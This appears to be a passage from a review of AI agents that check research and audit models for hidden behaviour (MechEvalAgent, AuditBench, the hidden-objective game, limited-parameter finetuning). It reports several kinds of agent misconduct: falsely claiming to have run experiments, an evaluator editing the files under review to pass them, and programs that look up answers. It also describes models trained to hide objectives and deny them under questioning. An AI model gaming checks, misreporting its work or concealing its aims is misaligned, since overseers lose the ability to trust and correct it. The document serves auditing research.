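An evaluator can also examine how the agent reached its conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduce MechEvalAgent, an agent built on Claude Code that reads a research report and runs the code behind it. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

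MechEvalAgent checks three things:

- Coherence: do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a new session with no access to the report get the same results?
- Generalizability: does the finding extend to another model, new data or a related task?

One agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit and reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit slightly favoured the wrong name when run by itself, retaining −4.2 per cent of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87 per cent for the published circuit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the famous conclusion. In another project, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

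*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk about an earlier stage of the project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking that its components were on the list of allowed components, which doesn't test whether the circuit works. Human projects also had gaps. One reported two sets of experiments without including their code.

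MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 per cent of its judgments. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent for versions that were given only the report or could read the code but not run it. The full version found 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers found, and 51 that they had missed. In one of the 20 problems it missed, an agent reported a neuron's effect on a single translation task as if it were the average over all tasks.

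These figures depend on the judgement of three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. The paper also reports that over 90 per cent of projects had a reproducibility failure. This is less serious than it sounds, because a project counted as a failure if it failed a single check in any of three runs, and one of the checks was for redundant code.

The evaluator also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so the team restricted its access to files and monitored them for changes. Tan acknowledged that the researchers did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

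Code can also run perfectly and give the wrong answer every time. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The auditors could reproduce the results of 85 per cent of the articles, but they found substantive coding errors in 26 articles.

### Agents as referees

A much larger test of agents as reviewers, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, appeared in November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 papers, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work.

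Referees that read only the text were poor at telling good papers from bad ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed a limitation that the broken drafts had hidden. Because the referees objected about equally often in both cases, their objections would give an editor almost no information about whether a draft was flawed.

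Criticisms became much more useful when an agent turned them into code. One guest editor wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' objections on the original data. The paper's main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of objections the referee had called major, and in 24 of the 120 tests of those called minor. Testing was therefore necessary to tell which of the major objections were serious.

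When the referees were unavailable, an agent editor checked three submissions by reading their code and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the right answers, and another replaced failed attempts with correct ones. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

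Agents often misinterpreted non-significant results. Of 552 abstracts that reported them, 68 per cent treated them as proof of no effect, although a small experiment can miss a real effect. Rerunning the code would not reveal the error, because the agents drew the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Researchers also can't rely on a second agent to notice it, because agents from the same model family shared blind spots, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

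Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. Two Gemini models made that comparison by reading the papers' text, without running any code. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a basic check with scrambled words. The apparent advantage in rigour is therefore weak evidence that the agents' findings are more reliable.

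Agents can do very well at the narrower task of checking claims against research records. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system that keeps detailed records of its research, auditing agents looked for claims that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. With those records, the best auditor reached an F1 of 0.965, finding nearly all of the corrupted claims and raising few false alarms. Corrupted claims conflict with the records, but an overconfident interpretation may agree with every recorded number, so an auditor needs other evidence to detect it.

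### Belief heads

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that looks for mechanisms nobody has described before. A person chooses the topic, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and verify the results. The verification agent first checks that every reported number comes from a completed experiment. If the evidence supports the conclusion, the agent tests whether the conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. Another agent reviews weak findings with the help of a different language model and sends them back for revision.

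The team also had the system test claims from 16 recent papers without seeing the papers. Human experts scored it between 83 and 92 per cent on four aspects of its work, ahead of Claude Code. That is good evidence that it can run experiments competently. But the claims came from the papers, so the results don't show how often the system's own hypotheses are right.

One of its original findings concerns how models handle other people's beliefs. A prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final was held in Los Angeles, when it was actually in New Jersey. The model is then asked either what James thinks or what is true. An answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 0.5.

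Mechanist ranked the attention heads in Pythia-1B by how strongly small changes to their weights would affect each task. It then switched off the highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Question | Correct answer | All heads on | Head 1 in layer 4 off | Three other heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does James think? | Los Angeles | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
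| What is true? | New Jersey | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Wang, Fang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for the two questions. Switching off the head in layer 4 barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text, and switching off random heads had little effect on either task. Mechanist found a single head with a similar role in each of six other models, from three families. The layer 4 head therefore very likely does something Pythia-1B needs to answer the first question and matters much less for the second.

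The experiment does not establish what the head does. In the published templates, a question about James's belief repeats his name ("James believes ... James thinks ..."), but a question about reality does not. The head might detect the repeated name and help the model copy the place that came with it. That would explain why switching off the head harms performance on belief questions but hardly changes it on reality questions, even if the head has nothing specifically to do with belief. Repeating the original prompts on more models could not separate these explanations, but a prompt about an object could help: "The old poster puts the final in Los Angeles. The old poster says the final is in". If switching off the head did as much damage on this prompt, its function would be broader than tracking beliefs.

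The other three heads also have a simpler possible explanation. They may just discourage the model from repeating a place mentioned in the prompt. Without them, the model chose Los Angeles every time for the first question and 79 per cent of the time for the second.

Mechanist also tried to use the discovery to improve accuracy. It used a small classifier to identify the type of question, then amplified the corresponding heads. On new facts, this raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt. This suggests that the heads can influence the answer as well as being necessary for it. But the largest gain, 15.3 points, came in Pythia-410M, the one model in which Mechanist had failed to locate the heads cleanly. Amplification can evidently help without a well-identified mechanism, so better performance is only modest support for the theory.

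The heads also seem less neatly organised in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the set of heads for the question about reality grew to 25. The team could test only the behaviour of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so nobody knows whether these models have belief heads.

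## Can agents find behaviour that a model was trained to conceal?

When Mechanist asked Pythia-1B what James believes, the answer was representative of how the model behaves. An investigator can't rely on a model's answers in this way if somebody has trained it to hide the behaviour in question. Such a model may act normally in most conversations and, when a user asks about the behaviour, deny it or offer an innocent explanation. The investigator also has no list of components or concept to look for, and must first find out what is odd about the model. Researchers call this work alignment auditing.

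### A hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find out what it was. The objective was to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, which developers use in training to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers planted this objective by first training the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why. A team that noticed the chocolate bias still had to find the objective behind all the biases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three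 of the four teams did.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. In one conversation, the model gave the efficiency of photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds. When the user asked about this, an early version attributed it to biased reward models and cited the Oxford study. After being trained not to make such admissions, the model replied that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. An automated questioner then got almost no confessions, even when it already knew the objective.

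A person can play this game only once, because they then know the answer, but researchers can restart an agent as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of its games. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the team ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Extra attempts alone would account for some of this gain, because four independent runs, each with a 13 per cent chance of winning, would include at least one win 43 per cent of the time. The system would still have to recognise the right answer, though. The team also developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both win rates.

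Anthropic built two more agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for anything worrying by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The investigator's successes depended on interpretability tools and on searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own documents but failed with one that was not. The first autoencoder may have been an indirect way to search those documents, and a real auditor might not have access to them.

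Anthropic repeated the game with tools trained only on general text. One was its natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool and no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without the tool. The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it could draw on what the target had learned.

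More data sometimes made the agents perform worse. They did better when they could search only the early training documents than when they could search everything. When they had all the data, they looked mainly at the later stages of training because they expected the fault to lie there.

### Fifty-six models

A single target can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in a particular setting. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

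The team planted each behaviour either by demonstration or by description. To demonstrate a behaviour, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To describe a behaviour, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which it had behaved this way.

They then trained the models not to confess. They collected conversations in which an automated questioner had drawn out a confession, and used a language model to rewrite the answers without it. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The rest also learned to avoid the original confessions through KTO, a method that uses both good and bad examples. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without this training, models taught by demonstration confessed in about 9 per cent of tests and models taught by description in about 51 per cent. KTO reduced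 these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent.

The investigator in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can give the target instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation, and it usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to ten guesses. An LLM judge counts the investigation as a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour. AuditBench ran 16 investigations of each target with each set of tools.

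Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real audit, where someone would have to follow up nine false leads. An agent that always submitted the same ten guesses would succeed 36 per cent of the time without querying the target if those guesses covered five of the 14 behaviours. The extra guesses matter less when comparing tools, since the agent gets ten with each tool.

Checking for false alarms requires a separate test on harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

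Three of the AuditBench tools get text from the target in unusual ways. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes what a user might say. In text completion, the target continues a passage with no conversation around it. An enhanced version of each tool has another language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and returns the results.

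| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, basic version | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked especially well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. Plain chat rarely revealed this behaviour, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

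Tools that read or change the target's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. The five tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. On models taught by description and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models taught by demonstration, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

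Tools that read a model's internals could still help a great deal with a particular target. In tests on a model that argues against AI regulation, an agent using plain chat found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included several about governing AI, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Prefilling with varied prompts, which needs no access to the internals, worked in 15.

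### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. Some tools produced good evidence by this standard but did not make the agent more successful. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

Agents often left a useful tool unused, much as agents in CausaLab did with many of their interventions. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. When they used prefilling, agents often made the target begin its response with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The enhanced versions helped partly because they did not rely on the agent to think of good prompts.

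A noisy tool could also draw the agent away from a better approach. One tool gave the agent summaries of earlier conversations between the target and Petri, another auditing agent. With these summaries, the agent noticed more often that a model defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). But it noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60), because it followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because they often admitted to faults they did not have.

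Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. This is a strong clue for someone who knows the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the test without an agent knew the answer, so part of the gap arises because recognising a clue is easier than working out what it might mean.

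These results come from a small investigator and particular versions of the tools, and both can improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective form of honesty steering, which changes the model's activity only at tokens where it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. On AuditBench models taught by description, this method doubled the rate at which the investigator found the behaviour, so the poor result for honesty steering in the original tests is weak evidence against steering in general.

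### Planted and natural behaviour

Success rates also depended heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models taught by description, even after KTO training. On models taught by demonstration and trained with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

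Text completion may work so well on models taught by description because they learned the behaviour by continuing documents. The target may just be repeating what it read. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a similar problem with models trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts. Asking such a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was effective at exposing the false beliefs, but only because of how the documents were written.

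A behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may have no document that describes it, and it may develop from many scattered examples. Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained each model intensively on one behaviour, and such training can leave clear traces in the model's activity. The 58 per cent figure is an average over four ways of planting a behaviour, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles ordinary training.

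Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative of natural ones, but points out that they provide a known answer. This is a good reply, because researchers can't count what an audit missed unless they know what was there. They do know of some natural behaviours, including several that Anthropic's agents found in Claude Opus 4, but a list of behaviours already found may leave out those that are hardest to find. Planting behaviours in several ways is a partial remedy, since it can show that a tool works only on behaviours planted by one kind of training.

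### Retraining as an experiment

An auditor can also change the target's weights and see how easily the behaviour appears. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the target on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random fraction of the weights that such training would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. The fraction must be large enough for some models to learn the behaviour but small enough that not all do, and the useful range was usually between 3 and 25 per cent.

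Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues divide by the result of unrestricted training:

R = score after training a fraction p of the weights / score after training all of them

An LLM judge scores how strongly the target model shows the behaviour. If the score is 80 after unrestricted training and 40 after training only 5 per cent of the weights, R is 0.5. The auditor then compares this R with the R for another model, or for a behaviour that the target is not thought to have.

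In the first experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. They tried ten methods of tricking the models into revealing the hidden behaviour, but none distinguished the two models in a pair. After they trained 5 per cent of each model's weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the other in every pair.

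They also trained each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but learned the other behaviours less fully. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn. The four models' results are good evidence that the method detects a specific behaviour and not a general readiness to misbehave.

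The method also separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. All seven had learned their behaviour by demonstration and gone through KTO, the combination on which the other tools had helped least. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that argues against AI regulation, they were examples of dismissing a company's internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment. However, Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, and Qwen3-14B had none of the seven models' extra training. Comparing the seven with AuditBench models that have other behaviours would be a fairer test.

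The tests on natural behaviour are more relevant to a real audit. After several turns of conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if it were in distress, while two models of similar size do not. Training 15 to 25 per cent of the weights was enough to fully elicit this behaviour in Gemma but not in the other two. Gemma also learned to express distress more easily than it learned to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence.

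A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but safety training might make anger and drug advice harder to bring out in any model. Running the same three tests on a model that doesn't make false claims about code would help to settle whether this explains the difference.

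Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only test for behaviour that the auditor already suspects, and it does not reveal what triggers that behaviour in normal use. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used training to expose models that deliberately underperform, but the training sometimes improved the scores of benign models too, which made false alarms a problem.

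Another form of training can supply the suspicion. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a fine-tuned model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + τ

where θ₀ is the original model and τ is the change made by fine-tuning. An introspection adapter is an add-on that makes the model describe in words how τ changed its behaviour. Researchers train the adapter on models whose changes they know, then attach it to one they haven't seen. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), 50 of the 56 AuditBench models disclosed their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. An auditor without the answer would still have to separate these disclosures from any false ones, perhaps by limited-parameter fine-tuning on each candidate.

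### From a behaviour to its cause

An agent can name a behaviour without knowing what produces it. AuditBench gives an agent full credit for guessing that a model praises Anthropic's researchers, even if the agent can't explain how the model recognises them or how recognising them changes its answers.

The AuditBench team traced the cause of one behaviour they had not planted. While checking 11,060 transcripts, they noticed that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all of these models had been trained with KTO. The team found that in about 11 per cent of the KTO training pairs, the answer marked as good was a user's message. They corrected the data and retrained the models, and in the worst case the rate of this behaviour fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that the faulty pairs caused the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which parts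 of the network produce it.

In the auditing game, an agent had to find one explanation for many behaviours. In a typical win with the natural language autoencoder, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the tool's description of the target's activity. The tool helped agents connect the odd behaviours, but not find significantly more of them. To win, an agent had to show that the target knew its habits matched documented biases, but a model could know this without the knowledge causing its habits.

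*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects more generally that the tool's training does not check whether a description is true, and favours tests that intervene on the proposed cause. In one of its examples, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

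A similar test for the hidden objective would be to suppress the model's representation of reward-model bias and check whether its odd habits weaken together. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that could be suppressed for this test. It was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and when the model read about the Oxford study. So far this is only a correlation, and in the original Llama model the feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects.

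Their evidence from behaviour is stronger. They trained the model with rewards for exploiting all but five of the biases, and it began to exploit those five more often too. If it had learned to exploit each bias separately, rewarding some of them should not have strengthened the others.
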